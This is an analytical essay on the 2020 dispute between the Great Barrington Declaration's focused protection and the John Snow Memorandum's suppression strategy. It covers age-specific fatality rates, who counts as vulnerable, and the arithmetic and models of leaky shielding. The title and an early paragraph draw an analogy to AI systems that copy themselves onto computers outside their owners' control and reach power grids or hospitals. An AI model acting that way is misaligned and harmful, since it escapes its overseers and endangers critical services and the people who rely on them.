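# Focused protection versus broad suppression in the 2020 COVID-19 debate, and what the dispute implies for protecting key systems from spreading AI

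## The two documents of October 2020 and what they disagreed about

In October 2020, two groups of scientists published short statements that recommended opposite strategies against COVID-19. The Great Barrington Declaration, which three academics signed on 4 October, called for focused protection, in which governments would concentrate on protecting people at high risk of death while everyone else lived normally and gained immunity by catching the virus. The John Snow Memorandum, which appeared in the medical journal *The Lancet* on 15 October with 31 authors, called for suppression, which meant using measures across the whole population to bring infections to a low level and keep them there until vaccines arrived.

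Anyone defending a few critical points against something that copies itself must decide whether guarding those points is enough or whether the spread must also be reduced. In 2020 governments faced this choice in protecting nursing homes from a virus, and they had to make it quickly and with poor data. The same choice arises with AI systems that can copy themselves onto computers outside their owners' control and from there reach power grids or hospitals.

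### The second wave and the terms of the argument

Europe's first wave had ebbed over the summer, but by late September cases were climbing again, winter was close and no Western country had approved a vaccine. The Memorandum, formally titled *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Alwan, Burgess and colleagues, 2020), reported more than 35 million infections worldwide and more than a million recorded deaths. In Britain, where much of the argument took place, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the government. On 21 September, SAGE warned that new infections might be doubling every 7 days, a pace that multiplies cases sixteenfold in four weeks (*SAGE 58 minutes*, 2020). Three days later, it put the country's R at 1.2 to 1.5 (*SAGE 59 minutes*, 2020).

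R is the average number of people whom one case goes on to infect. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. At an R of 1.3, a thousand cases lead to about 3,700 new cases in the fifth round of infection; at 0.7, they lead to about 170. R0 is the value of R when nobody is immune and nobody changes behaviour. The R that SAGE estimated in September was lower than R0 because some people had already had the virus and most were still being careful.

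Slowing an epidemic and suppressing it are different aims, and the difference is whether R falls below 1. Measures that cut R from 2.5 to 1.3, for example, slow the epidemic. The peak comes later and lower, and hospitals cope better, but infections keep rising until enough people are immune. That point is the herd immunity threshold, which in the simplest models is 1 − 1/R0. Measures that push R below 1 suppress the epidemic, but it grows again when they lapse unless something else, such as contact tracing or a vaccine, keeps R below 1. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, estimated that all the measures of Britain's March lockdown together had brought R to about 0.7. He therefore concluded in *The second wave and the urgent need to tighten social-distance measures* (Edmunds 2020) that one or two measures would not be enough.

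Edmunds's short paper also shows how much the projected death toll depends on the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people, diagnosed or not, who die. By his figures, about 7% of the British population had caught the virus and around 50,000 had died. In a population of 67 million, that implies roughly one death per hundred infections. Edmunds wrote that letting the epidemic run through the other 93% would kill around half a million. Simple scaling gives about 660,000, so he presumably allowed for the epidemic burning out before it reached everyone. Both numbers assume that later infections would strike the same mix of old and young as the first ones, a mix the Declaration held that a government could change.

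Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes above what would be expected without a pandemic. It includes COVID-19 deaths that no doctor diagnosed, which makes it better than official counts for comparing countries. It also includes deaths from missed cancer treatment or untreated heart attacks, so a high figure does not by itself show whether the virus or the response to it caused the deaths.

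Restrictions are legal or official limits on contact, such as closures, gathering limits and stay-at-home orders. A lockdown is a general stay-at-home order, which is how Alwan and colleagues used the word. The Great Barrington Declaration's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) used it much more broadly, counting hybrid schooling, partially closed restaurants, cancelled dental visits and quarantine rules as parts of a lockdown. A country with half its pupils at home and no stay-at-home order was therefore locked down only by the Declaration's definition. Some of the later disagreement about what lockdowns achieved, or what harm they did, comes from this difference in definitions.

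### A rehearsal in Downing Street

Scientists had presented both strategies to the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, two weeks before the Declaration. On 20 September he held a video call on the question "Should government intervene now and if so, how?" The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Covid-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2023) contains the guest list and several of the papers. Five scientists had each sent in a page: Edmunds; Sunetra Gupta, a theoretical epidemiologist at Oxford; Carl Heneghan, who directed Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine; Anders Tegnell, who led Sweden's response; and Angela McLean, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser.

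Gupta's page outlines the Declaration's argument. She argued that governments did not take extraordinary measures against influenza, so the first step was to test whether COVID-19 was deadlier. If it was, she saw two options. One was to restrict everybody until a vaccine came, at "a huge social and economic cost" and with no assurance that anyone could keep it up for long enough. The other was to protect the vulnerable while people at low risk accumulated immunity. Everyone outside the low-risk group would be allowed and helped to keep their distance from others to a degree "commensurate with their risk". Tegnell answered yes to the question on the agenda and called it a myth that Sweden had done nothing.

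Johnson questioned each scientist in turn, so the call did not turn into a debate. The next day Gupta and Heneghan (2020), in *Papers for Meeting with the Prime Minister*, complained to the organisers that the format had given them no chance to answer Edmunds and McLean. They also objected to a chart Edmunds had shown, on which countries that locked down earlier had fewer deaths. They wrote that the chart was months old and that Peru, with the strictest lockdown in the world, had since risen to the worst excess mortality.

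Accounts differ on who took which position. In *Witness Statement of Professor Sunetra Gupta*, prepared for the Inquiry, Gupta recalled that everyone except Edmunds broadly favoured Tegnell's approach, and that McLean wanted Britain to do whatever Tegnell was doing. But in their email of 21 September, Gupta and Heneghan grouped McLean with Edmunds as people whose arguments they had wanted to rebut. The email is the better evidence because they wrote it within a day of the events.

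SAGE met the same day, 21 September, and put a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown to return infections to a low level, at the top of its list of measures to consider immediately. It also conceded, in the other side's favour, that many of the measures would hit the poorest hardest and that the evidence on single interventions was generally weak. Johnson rejected the circuit-breaker, and England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November, according to the official summary that Owl (2025) reproduced in *Covid Inquiry*, a post on a local news blog. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that England's autumn restrictions were weak and let the virus keep spreading rapidly. Heneghan has not accepted this verdict, and in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) called the Inquiry's report thorough but objected that it takes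 its premises at face value.

### The Great Barrington Declaration

After the September call, Gupta, Heneghan and the oncologist Karol Sikora published an open letter on COVID-19 policy, and American academics got in touch. Gupta travelled to Great Barrington, Massachusetts, and met Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician and epidemiologist at Harvard, and Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist at Stanford. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, hosted them. Gupta has since insisted that the institute only provided the venue and did not pay them.

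In the one-page *Great Barrington Declaration*, Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya (2020) began with the harms of existing policy: fewer childhood vaccinations and cancer screenings, worse heart disease, and worse mental health. They expected these harms to raise excess mortality "in years to come" and to fall most heavily on the working class and the young. They called keeping students out of school "a grave injustice" and said that continuing these policies until a vaccine was available would do irreparable damage.

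The rest of the Declaration depends on its next claim, which is about risk. It states that vulnerability to death from COVID-19 was more than a thousand times higher in the old and infirm than in the young, and that for children the disease was less dangerous than influenza. This ratio compares the two ends of the scale, and the Declaration gives no age or medical condition to mark where "vulnerable" begins.

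The third claim was that all populations would eventually reach herd immunity, which the Great Barrington Declaration defined as "the point at which the rate of new infections is stable". A vaccine could help but was not necessary. A stable rate of infection can be well above zero, and Gupta had acknowledged this in her September note, which said the vulnerable could expect a "reduced (but not zero)" risk once enough others were immune. Because it considered herd immunity inevitable, the Declaration argued for reaching it with the least death and social harm, by letting the people at lowest risk become infected.

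The Declaration gives only brief advice on shielding, which means reducing high-risk people's contacts so that infection does not reach them. It recommends that nursing homes employ staff who have already had the virus, test other staff and all visitors often, and rotate staff as little as possible. It also recommends that retired people living at home have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors when they can. It gives no other concrete advice on shielding, including for households where several generations live together. It refers instead to "a comprehensive and detailed list of measures" that public health professionals could carry out, but does not include the list.

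The Great Barrington Declaration was more specific about everybody else. Under its proposals, schools and universities would teach in person, restaurants would open, sport and concerts would resume, and young adults at low risk would go to work rather than work from home. Everyone would be expected to wash their hands and stay at home when sick. People at higher risk could join in if they wished, so the shielding was voluntary.

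The Declaration has no timetable, but Kulldorff and Gupta, who co-wrote it, gave one in *We Should Focus on Protecting the Vulnerable from COVID Infection*. They expected that with focused protection the pandemic would likely be over "in three to six months". They granted that completely separating old and young was impossible, but argued that existing policy had already moved infection from professionals who could work at home to workers who could not, and that moving it away from the old would be no harder. The comparison shows that policy can shift exposure between groups, but not by how much, and shielding the old needs a large shift.

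Not every signatory had the same reasons. The geographer Mike Hulme, an early co-signer, doubted that any vaccine would be a complete solution. In *COVID-19*, he expected that even such a vaccine would arrive too late to prevent enormous harm to society. His argument depends much more on when a vaccine arrived than on immunity.

### The John Snow Memorandum

Alwan and colleagues wrote of renewed interest in "a so-called herd immunity approach", which they described as allowing a large uncontrolled outbreak among low-risk people while protecting the vulnerable. They called it "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence" but did not name the Declaration.

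The Memorandum begins with the dangers of the disease. People infected with COVID-19 were several times as likely to die as people infected with seasonal influenza. Some, including young and previously healthy people, developed long COVID, symptoms that persist for months after the acute infection. The Declaration treats death as the harm from infection, and death is rare among the young. If infection can also disable people, those at low risk of death have more to lose by catching the virus, although in October 2020 nobody knew how many of them would be disabled.

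The John Snow Memorandum said that nobody yet knew how long immunity lasted, which was plainly true of a virus less than a year old. It also made a stronger claim, that immunity would wane, so a strategy based on infection would produce "recurrent epidemics" and leave the vulnerable at risk indefinitely. There was much less evidence for this claim, only the behaviour of seasonal coronaviruses and a first confirmed case of reinfection, from Hong Kong.

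The John Snow Memorandum also argued against separating vulnerable people from the rest of the population. By one estimate it cited, people at risk of severe illness made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions, and it called isolating so many for long "practically impossible and highly unethical". It said that experience in many countries showed that uncontrolled outbreaks could not be confined to one part of society. It also warned that an outbreak among the young would leave many workers too ill to work and fill hospitals, disrupting routine care for everyone.

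Instead of focused protection, the John Snow Memorandum recommended getting infections low enough for officials to spot each local outbreak, trace the contacts, isolate them and support them while they stayed at home. Some restrictions would probably have to continue in the short term to achieve this, but life could then return to near-normal without general restrictions. The memorandum called the spring lockdowns "essential to reduce mortality" but said they had damaged mental and physical health and the economy, often worst in countries that wasted the time gained. It cited Japan, Vietnam and New Zealand as proof that its approach could work, and it expected vaccines and treatments "within the coming months".

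The John Snow Memorandum is least detailed on how a country with tens of thousands of infections a day and a failing tracing system could reach New Zealand's position. It called for fixing such systems, much as the Great Barrington Declaration called for protecting nursing homes.

### Reception

*Covid-19* (2020), a news item in the *BMJ*, reported that almost 6,300 medical practitioners and public health scientists had already signed the Declaration by 7 October. The website's counter later passed 930,000, but the form was open to any "concerned citizen", so that number measures public support rather than expert opinion. According to PolitiFact (2020), health officials and thousands of doctors and scientists immediately denounced the plan as dangerous and nearly impossible to carry out.

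Within days the three authors were in Washington, where they presented their case to Alex Azar, the US health secretary, and met Scott Atlas, an adviser on the White House coronavirus task force who shared many of their views. Gupta dates the meeting with Azar to 6 October, but a press report of it is dated 5 October.

On 8 October Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, emailed Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute. In a passage reproduced in the Christian Post's *Francis Collins*, he wrote that the proposal from "the three fringe epidemiologists" was getting a lot of attention, and wanted "a quick and devastating published take down of its premises". Fauci replied that one was under way. The email became public because AIER, the Declaration's host, obtained it through a freedom of information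 request. *Wenstrup Issues Key Takeaways from Interview with Dr. Francis Collins*, a release from the Republican side of the House Oversight Committee, reports that Collins reaffirmed the criticism under questioning.

Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, publicly rejected the plan that November. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), he called it "scientifically weak, operationally impractical and ethically difficult". He wrote that populations never acquire full herd immunity to most of the major diseases he had worked on, so a policy cannot safely assume it. People without symptoms also spread this virus, which makes it very hard to keep the vulnerable away from everyone who might carry it.

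Gupta complains that her opponents preferred abuse to argument. In her witness statement she described "a vicious campaign to silence and impugn us", in which critics branded her and her co-authors right-wing extremists in the pay of the Koch brothers, the American industrialists, and a British member of parliament helped set up a website against them. Her complaint is partly justified. The September call gave no room for reply, and "fringe" was a poor description of professors at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, especially from someone with Collins's influence over research money. But Collins was asking for a published rebuttal, which is normal in science, and few academics get a hearing from a prime minister and a US health secretary within three weeks. Gupta herself accepted that many people had reasonably asked how focused protection would be delivered.

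### Replacement or supplement

The two documents disagree on that question, but they agree on more than their tone suggests. Both say that restrictions do harm and that the poor were suffering most from the course being followed at the time. Both call for schools and businesses to be working again and for special protection for the vulnerable. The John Snow Memorandum calls this protection "essential" but says it must go "hand-in-hand" with control of infection in the whole population. The Great Barrington Declaration proposes it as a replacement for that control.

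The difference matters because a shielded person's risk depends on the level of infection in the rest of the population multiplied by the leak, which is the share of normal exposure that shielding fails to remove. Suppose shielding removes 80% of exposure, leaving a leak of 20%. If infection is five times as common as it would have been under suppression, the shielded person is as exposed as an unshielded person would have been under suppression. Focused protection deliberately raises infection in the rest of the population for some months, so it has to make the leak very small.

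For the Declaration's strategy to work as its authors described, four things had to be true:

- The danger of COVID-19 falls overwhelmingly on a group of people whom officials can recognise in advance.
- Society can keep that group apart from infection while the virus moves freely through everyone else.
- Infection of the others yields immunity good enough to protect the vulnerable afterwards, and soon enough that the shielding does not have to last for years.
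- Restrictions cost more, in health as well as money, than they save.

The Memorandum's authors relied on four premises of their own:

- Governments can bring infections down to a low level and hold them there.
- Vaccines are near, so that the holding has an end.
- Immunity from infection is too unreliable to plan on.
- Uncontrolled spread costs more than the measures that prevent it, once long COVID, overwhelmed hospitals and sick workers are in the account.

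The last two premises on each list contradict each other more or less directly, but the first two do not. A country may well be unable either to shield its old people or to hold infections down, in which case both strategies fail there. Each strategy also depends on some of its premises more than others. Focused protection needs its first three together, because identifying a vulnerable group doesn't help if nobody can keep it apart, and keeping it apart is not enough if immunity never builds up outside it. Suppression could still make sense without its third premise, because even if infection gave excellent immunity, it could be better to wait a few months and get that immunity from a vaccine. But it depends heavily on its second, because a population that can bear restrictions for six months may not bear them for five years, and in early October 2020 there were no efficacy results yet from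 any Western vaccine trial.

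## Who counted as vulnerable, and how much of the danger fell on them

The Declaration's first premise was that the danger fell on a group officials could recognise in advance. COVID-19 killed old people far more often than young ones, which is among the best-supported claims either side made, and the Memorandum did not dispute it. But it is harder to define who belongs to the vulnerable group.

### How steeply the risk rose with age

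To find the infection fatality rate at a given age, researchers use antibody surveys to estimate how many people of that age have had the virus, then divide the deaths by that number. The surveys have to be good ones. One study of patients at Tokyo clinics found antibodies in 3.8% of them, while a random sample of the city's residents found 0.1%. Levin, Hanage and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19*, threw out samples of hospital patients and blood donors and kept 27 studies from wealthy countries. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted them well:

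log₁₀(fatality rate in %) = −3.27 + 0.0524 × age

On this line the risk of death doubles with roughly every six years of age and rises tenfold with every 19.

*Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), a later synthesis by the COVID-19 Forecasting Team, drew on 718 age-specific surveys from 36 countries. The team estimated deaths from excess mortality instead of official counts, corrected for antibodies that fade below what a test can detect, and allowed the fatality ratio to change with age at a varying rate.

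| Age | Levin and colleagues | Forecasting Team |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.003% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 55 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 65 | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 75 | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 85 | 15% | 13% |

The two estimates agree closely for ages 65 to 85, which account for most of the deaths. At age 25 they differ by a factor of three, which matters for the Declaration's thousand-fold claim.

That claim is right about children. By the Forecasting Team's figures, an infected 80-year-old was about 3,500 times as likely to die as an infected seven-year-old, the age of lowest risk. The Great Barrington Declaration's FAQ describes the thousand-fold gap as one between "the oldest and youngest", which these figures easily support. Whether the claim holds for young adults depends on the synthesis, since the ratio between ages 20 and 80 is about 1,400 on Levin's line but 580 in the Forecasting Team's later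 figures. The Declaration also wanted many people well past 20 back at work and in restaurants, and the gap was smaller for them. By the Forecasting Team's figures, an infected 80-year-old's risk of death was 140 times that of a 30-year-old and only 19 times that of a 50-year-old.

In October 2020 researchers also disagreed about the average infection fatality rate. Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, reported a median of 0.27% across 51 locations, about a quarter of what Edmunds's figures implied for Britain. Differences in age explain most of the gap. Levin and colleagues found that the ages of the people infected explained about 90% of the variation between places. Their example is Manaus, in Brazil, where about 66% of residents had caught the virus by August 2020 and nearly 90% were under 50. The relationship between age and fatality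 predicts a rate of 0.22% there, and the observed rate was about 0.2%. They put England's rate at about 1.5%, so a worldwide median is of little use to a country with many old people.

The same work contains the best argument for the Declaration's premise. Levin and colleagues described two scenarios for the United States, both ending with about 20% of the population infected. If infection spread evenly across ages, nearly 900,000 people would die; if few of the new infections reached vulnerable age groups, about 350,000 would. They concluded that protecting those groups could substantially reduce deaths. William Hanage, the second author, also signed the Memorandum, so it was possible to accept that risk varied with age without supporting the Declaration's strategy. Levin and colleagues gave two of the reasons when they warned that keeping an outbreak among the young away from older adults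 may be very difficult, and that the middle-aged were in danger too. For an infected person aged 55 to 64 in England, the risk of dying was more than 200 times the annual risk of dying in a car crash.

The Forecasting Team estimated that Britain's overall fatality rate also fell, from 1.57% in April 2020 to 1.20% in January 2021, before vaccines could have had much effect. It suggested that better treatment explained a similar fall worldwide. Delaying an infection by nine months therefore made it less dangerous, even without a vaccine.

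### Where to draw the line

The risk of dying from COVID-19 rises gradually with age, with no sudden jump. A person of 69 and a person of 71 run nearly the same risk, so the data give no basis for classing only one of them as vulnerable. Far more people are at ages where the risk is moderate than at ages where it is extreme, so there can still be a great many deaths among those at lower risk.

The *Great Barrington Declaration* mentions people "at minimal risk of death" and those "at highest risk", but no one in between. Yet it calls for everyone who is "not vulnerable" to resume normal life immediately. A healthy 62-year-old, with a risk of about 1.2%, could not have told from the text which group they were in.

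A rough calculation for the United Kingdom shows how much depends on the choice of whom to protect. It combines the Forecasting Team's rates with rounded population figures for mid-2020: 3.4 million people aged 80 and over, 5.7 million in their seventies, 7.2 million in their sixties and about 51 million under 60. The third column below gives the share of all deaths that would fall outside the protected group if the virus infected the same proportion of people at every age. The last column is based on the assumptions that shielding works perfectly and that 60% of everyone else catches the virus, which is roughly the herd immunity threshold for an R0 of 2.5.

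| Protect everyone aged | Share of population to protect | Share of expected deaths left outside | Deaths outside if 60% there are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and over | 5% | 50% | 285,000 |
| 70 and over | 14% | 22% | 130,000 |
| 60 and over | 24% | 10% | 55,000 |

With no shielding at all, the same method gives about 570,000 deaths, close to the half million that Edmunds projected.

With a cut-off age of 80, the protected group is small enough that it could plausibly be supplied and tested, but half of the expected deaths are outside it. A cut-off of 60 leaves only a tenth of the deaths outside, but the group is then a quarter of the country and includes millions of people who still work, some of them in hospitals and care homes. A cut-off of 70 is probably the best of the three, but it still means shielding nine million people and accepting about 130,000 deaths among everyone else,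 even if no infections reach the shielded group.

These estimates are for an average person of each age, but risk varied a lot among people of the same age. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income*, found that people under 65 in New York City died at higher rates than people of the same age in most of the other places they studied. An age cut-off that suits one city may therefore leave out more of the risk in another.

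### Seven per cent or thirty

Alwan and colleagues wrote in the Memorandum that up to 30% of people in some regions were vulnerable. That figure appears to come from a modelling study that Andrew Clark, Mark Jit and colleagues published in *The Lancet Global Health* in June 2020. They estimated that 22% of the world's population had at least one condition on a list that included diabetes, heart disease and chronic lung disease, with higher shares in countries with older populations. They also estimated that only about 4% of the world's population were at high risk, meaning that they would need hospital treatment if infected. The Memorandum's 30% corresponds to the broader count, which is a defensible definition of "at risk" but makes shielding look harder than the narrower one does.

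England's government used a narrower definition. It advised people to shield if they were on its list of the "clinically extremely vulnerable", which covered conditions such as organ transplants, certain cancers and severe lung disease, but not old age alone. Smith, Yates and Ashby (2022), in *Critical weaknesses in shielding strategies for COVID-19*, used this list to set the size of their high-risk group at 7% of the population. They then simulated an epidemic in an English city of a million people. With no shielding, 415 in every 100,000 people died. With perfect shielding, 88 did, almost all of them outside the protected group. That rate would mean nearly 50,000 deaths across England, and intensive care would still have needed more than ten times the beds it had.

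Smith and colleagues meant that result as a criticism of focused protection, but their assumptions about who dies favored the strategy. They gave the high-risk 7% a fatality rate of 5% and everyone else a rate of 0.1%, so those assumptions alone put nearly four-fifths of the deaths in the high-risk group. The real list separated people by risk less cleanly, because it left out many healthy people in their eighties. In the British example above, the average fatality rate for everyone under 70 is nearly 0.4%, about four times what Smith and colleagues assumed for their low-risk group.

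Other writers defined the vulnerable differently. *The Great Barrington Declaration is dangerous (2020)*, a critique on a medical anthropology site, pointed out that over 35% of Americans were obese and 13% of American adults had diabetes, both of which raise the risk of severe illness. COVID Collaborative's *An End in Sight* (2022), a later American plan built around vaccines and antiviral drugs, counted everyone aged 65 and over plus younger residents of long-term care. Jonathan Howard, a neurologist and a persistent critic of the Declaration, wrote in Science-Based Medicine that the Declaration's authors meant people older than 60 to 70. The group over 60 is nearly twice as large as the group over 70.

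Counting conditions inflates the group, because a raised risk is not the same as a high one. On Levin's line, a condition that doubles someone's risk is equivalent to being about six years older. A 30-year-old with such a condition would have a risk of roughly 0.1%, the same as a healthy person of 35 or 36 and about a ninth of a healthy 60-year-old's. Putting every obese or diabetic adult in the protected group would sweep in tens of millions of people whose chance of dying was small. (Their chance of a hospital stay or of long COVID is another matter.)

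So the two sides could mean very different groups by "the vulnerable". If officials had gone by age alone, shielding 7% of the British population would have meant shielding everyone over about 77, and shielding 30% would have meant everyone over about 56. The first group is small, but about 40% of expected deaths fall outside it. Only about 7% fall outside the second, but it contains 20 million people. A supporter of focused protection who used the small group to estimate the burden of shielding and the large group to estimate the lives saved would have found the plan far better than it was. Critics could make the opposite mistake by combining the burden of shielding the large group with the deaths expected outside the small one. The Declaration could have prevented both mistakes by naming an age.

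### Could officials have picked people out more precisely?

Age is a crude measure of risk, and a better one would shrink the vulnerable group without leaving more deaths outside it. On 20 October 2020, sixteen days after the Declaration, a team led from Oxford published such a measure, the QCovid risk score, in the *BMJ*. It combines age, sex, ethnicity, weight, deprivation and many medical conditions. The team built it on the health records of about six million adults in England and tested it on two million others. The 5% of adults with the highest scores accounted for about three-quarters of the COVID-19 deaths, and the top 20% accounted for 94%.

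That is a better result than age alone gives in the example above, where the oldest 5% account for half of the deaths. It supports the Declaration more than its critics usually acknowledge, since officials could have recognised most of the people who were going to die. England's government did use the score, but only in February 2021, when vaccination was already under way. It then added some 1.7 million people to the shielding list.

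QCovid's risk score predicted who would both catch the virus and die of it during the spring of 2020, when most of the country was staying at home and the virus was getting into care homes. Some people scored highly partly because they were exposed, so a strategy that deliberately changed who was exposed would also have changed who died. It is also unclear how much medical conditions add to the risk of death once a person is infected. Levin and colleagues cite a study of volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health database, which found that among those who tested positive, frailty and existing illness added almost nothing to age and sex in predicting who would die. Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general population and few live in care homes, so the study probably understates the effect, and the true figure is likely somewhere between its result and QCovid's.

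Nursing home residents were the easiest vulnerable people to find, because they could be identified by address, without a risk score. An article in Next Avenue, an American magazine for older readers, reported that nursing homes accounted for at least 40% of US coronavirus deaths, although only about 4% of Americans aged 65 and over lived in nursing homes and other residential care. For everyone else, "over 65" is a poor category because the death rate varied so much within it. The same article put the rate at 481 per 100,000 among people aged 85 and over, compared with 63 per 100,000 among those aged 65 to 74.

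### Making the group smaller

Five years later Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the Declaration, proposed something different. He was by then director of the NIH, whose earlier head had called him a fringe epidemiologist. In November 2025 he and his deputy, Matthew Memoli, published an essay on pandemic preparation in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank. Most of the essay attacks the existing programme of collecting unknown viruses from wildlife, testing whether they can infect human cells, and developing vaccines against the most threatening. They wanted to stop funding that work and instead study the pathogens already known to make people ill.

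Their alternative for the next pandemic is a healthier public. They argued that a "metabolically healthy population, physically active and eating nutritious food" would cope far better with a new pathogen, and that stopping smoking, controlling high blood pressure or diabetes, or walking more would help. They cited Sweden, whose results they credited partly to the health of its people. The essay does not mention focused protection. Its plan would reduce the number of vulnerable people before a virus arrived, whereas the Declaration would have separated vulnerable people from the virus.

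The virologist Angela Rasmussen and the physician Jeremy Faust answered the essay sentence by sentence in *A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed against pandemic preparedness*. They conceded its central point, with Faust agreeing that a healthier population would make the next pandemic less deadly. But they objected to treating this as a reason to give up the rest of pandemic preparedness, writing that "it is not either-or". Rasmussen added that viruses also kill fit people who eat well, and that many conditions that raise the risk from COVID-19 have nothing to do with metabolism. Howard made the simplest objection in his Science-Based Medicine piece, that nobody can reverse ageing. He also accused Bhattacharya of dropping focused protection once he became responsible for carrying it out. The essay doesn't mention focused protection, which is consistent with that charge but doesn't establish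 the motive.

The age curve shows roughly what the plan could achieve. Suppose better health halved everyone's risk of dying once infected, which would be an extraordinary success. It would prevent half of the deaths, more than many pandemic measures can. But halving the risk would be like making everyone about six years younger. An 80-year-old would still face a 4% chance of dying if infected, and a government that had drawn its line at 70 would now draw it at about 76. The vulnerable group would be smaller but would still need protecting. Halving the risk would also take decades of better habits, while a vaccine for COVID-19 took less than a year.

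Another problem with both the Declaration and the essay is that they assume the next pathogen will also spare the young and healthy. Howard noted that the average age at death in the 1918 influenza pandemic was 28.

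## Whether the vulnerable could be kept apart from the infected

Identifying vulnerable people protects them only if the virus then stays away from them. The Declaration's second premise was that it would, for an expected three to six months, while infection spread freely among everyone else. Nobody imagined complete separation, since frail people need carers and most of them live with somebody. The plan therefore depended on how well partial separation would protect them.

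### The arithmetic of leaks

Let H stand for the exposure that someone living normally builds up over a whole epidemic. It is the average number of times that person would catch the virus if catching it gave no immunity. Some people are luckier than others, and the probability of never catching it is exp(−H). A shielded person with leak q has an exposure of only qH, and so catches the virus with probability

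1 − exp(−qH)

In the simplest models, H for an unchecked epidemic is R0 multiplied by the share of people infected by the end. With an R0 of 3, such an epidemic infects about 94% of the population, so H is about 2.8. If a government instead holds infections to 10% of the population until vaccines arrive, H is about 0.1.

| Leak | Risk of infection, uncontrolled epidemic | Risk of infection, epidemic held to 10% |
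|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shielding) | 94% | 10% |
| 50% | 76% | 5% |
| 20% | 43% | 2% |
| 10% | 25% | 1% |
| 5% | 13% | 0.5% |

Removing 80% of a person's exposure is hard, and in the uncontrolled epidemic it only cuts the risk of infection by about half, from 94% to 43%. Someone living normally would encounter the virus nearly three times on average, so much of the shielding only prevents second and third encounters that would have made no difference. Lowering the risk to 10% requires removing more than 96% of exposure. In the controlled epidemic, people have that same risk without shielding.

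The formula is a simplification. Real epidemics usually infect fewer than 94% of people, partly because many people become cautious, and a leak does less damage in a smaller epidemic. With an R0 of 2, a leak of one fifth infects 27% of the protected instead of 43%. But the formula counts only infections that arrive from outside, and in a care home, one such infection can spread to dozens of residents.

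In the earlier British example with a cut-off age of 70, even perfect shielding would leave about 130,000 deaths among people under 70. A leak of one fifth would add roughly 120,000 among the over-70s.

### A leaky shield in a simulated city

Smith and colleagues tested leaky shielding in their simulated English city of a million people. Of the 70,000 residents at higher risk, about 7,200 lived in 192 care homes and the rest in the community. R0 was 3, and cases at first doubled about every three days. Shielding began on the first day and ended permanently once new cases fell below 60 per 100,000 a week, roughly the British level when official shielding advice ended in April 2021. The team ran each scenario 100 times to account for chance, and followed the city for 600 days.

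| Scenario | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| No shielding | 415 |
| Shielding 80% effective | 222 |
| Perfect shielding | 88 |
| Shielding 80% effective, low-risk people halve their contacts | 321 |
| Perfect shielding, low-risk people halve their contacts | 300 |

Reducing shielding from perfect to 80% effective multiplies deaths by two and a half, to 222 per 100,000, which would mean about 123,000 deaths across England. The leak formula explains most of this increase. If 43% of the high-risk group catch the virus and 5% of those die, the total would be about 240 per 100,000, close to the simulation's result.

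Smith and colleagues emphasised the comparison with perfect shielding, which makes imperfect shielding look like a failure. A supporter of the Declaration could fairly point out that imperfect shielding prevented nearly half of the deaths expected with no shielding at all. But in October 2020 the alternative being proposed was suppression, and hardly anyone wanted to let the epidemic run without protecting anybody.

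In the last two rows, fewer contacts lead to more deaths because shielding ends before the city reaches herd immunity. With perfect shielding and halved contacts, each case among low-risk people infects about 1.4 others, and an epidemic at that pace dies down after reaching about half of them. Cases fall below the cut-off, shielding ends, and everyone returns to normal contacts. Fewer than half of the city's people are then immune, short of the 67% needed for herd immunity with an R0 of 3, so R is about 1.6. A second wave begins, and the 70,000 high-risk people have neither shielding nor immunity. A hand calculation gives almost exactly the simulated 300 deaths per 100,000, about three-quarters of them in the high-risk group.

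Requests for directions on Apple's maps suggested that people had already cut their movement by around 70% in the week before England's first lockdown. The Declaration's plan needed low-risk people to catch the virus quickly, but it had no way to make them do so.

However, the result depends on the rule for ending shielding. A government that expected the second wave could keep the vulnerable shielded while everyone else went back to normal, so that the wave infected mostly low-risk people. That would bring deaths back towards 88 per 100,000 if the shielding stayed perfect, but vulnerable people would be asked to shield through two waves instead of one.

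Several other assumptions favoured shielding. In the main runs, immunity was complete and permanent, the virus never changed, and the fatality rate stayed the same even when demand for intensive care was around ten times capacity. One assumption, that people mixed at random within each group, worked against shielding, because random mixing makes an epidemic larger than it would be in a real city, where some people have few contacts.

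Smith and colleagues also simulated infections arriving from outside the city after shielding had ended. Deaths then rose steadily, even though the city had reached herd immunity overall. Care homes that had escaped the epidemic were still full of people with no immunity, so one imported case could start a local outbreak, much as measles breaks out in communities with low vaccination rates.

### Models that favour shielding

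Other modellers got better results from shielding, mostly by keeping some control over infection in the rest of the population. *Segmentation and shielding of the most vulnerable members of the population* (van Bunnik, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) divided people into three groups: the vulnerable (20% of the population), the "shielders" who live with or care for them (another 20%), and the remaining 60%. In the model, after a lockdown, the vulnerable got more protection than before while the general population regained some freedom.

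A second wave still came, but it peaked lower among the vulnerable than the first had. Over the following year, about 19% of them caught the virus, compared with 60% of everyone else. By the leak formula, those figures imply a leak of a little under a quarter, close to the one fifth in Smith's imperfect scenario. The vulnerable did much better than in that scenario because the epidemic around them was smaller.

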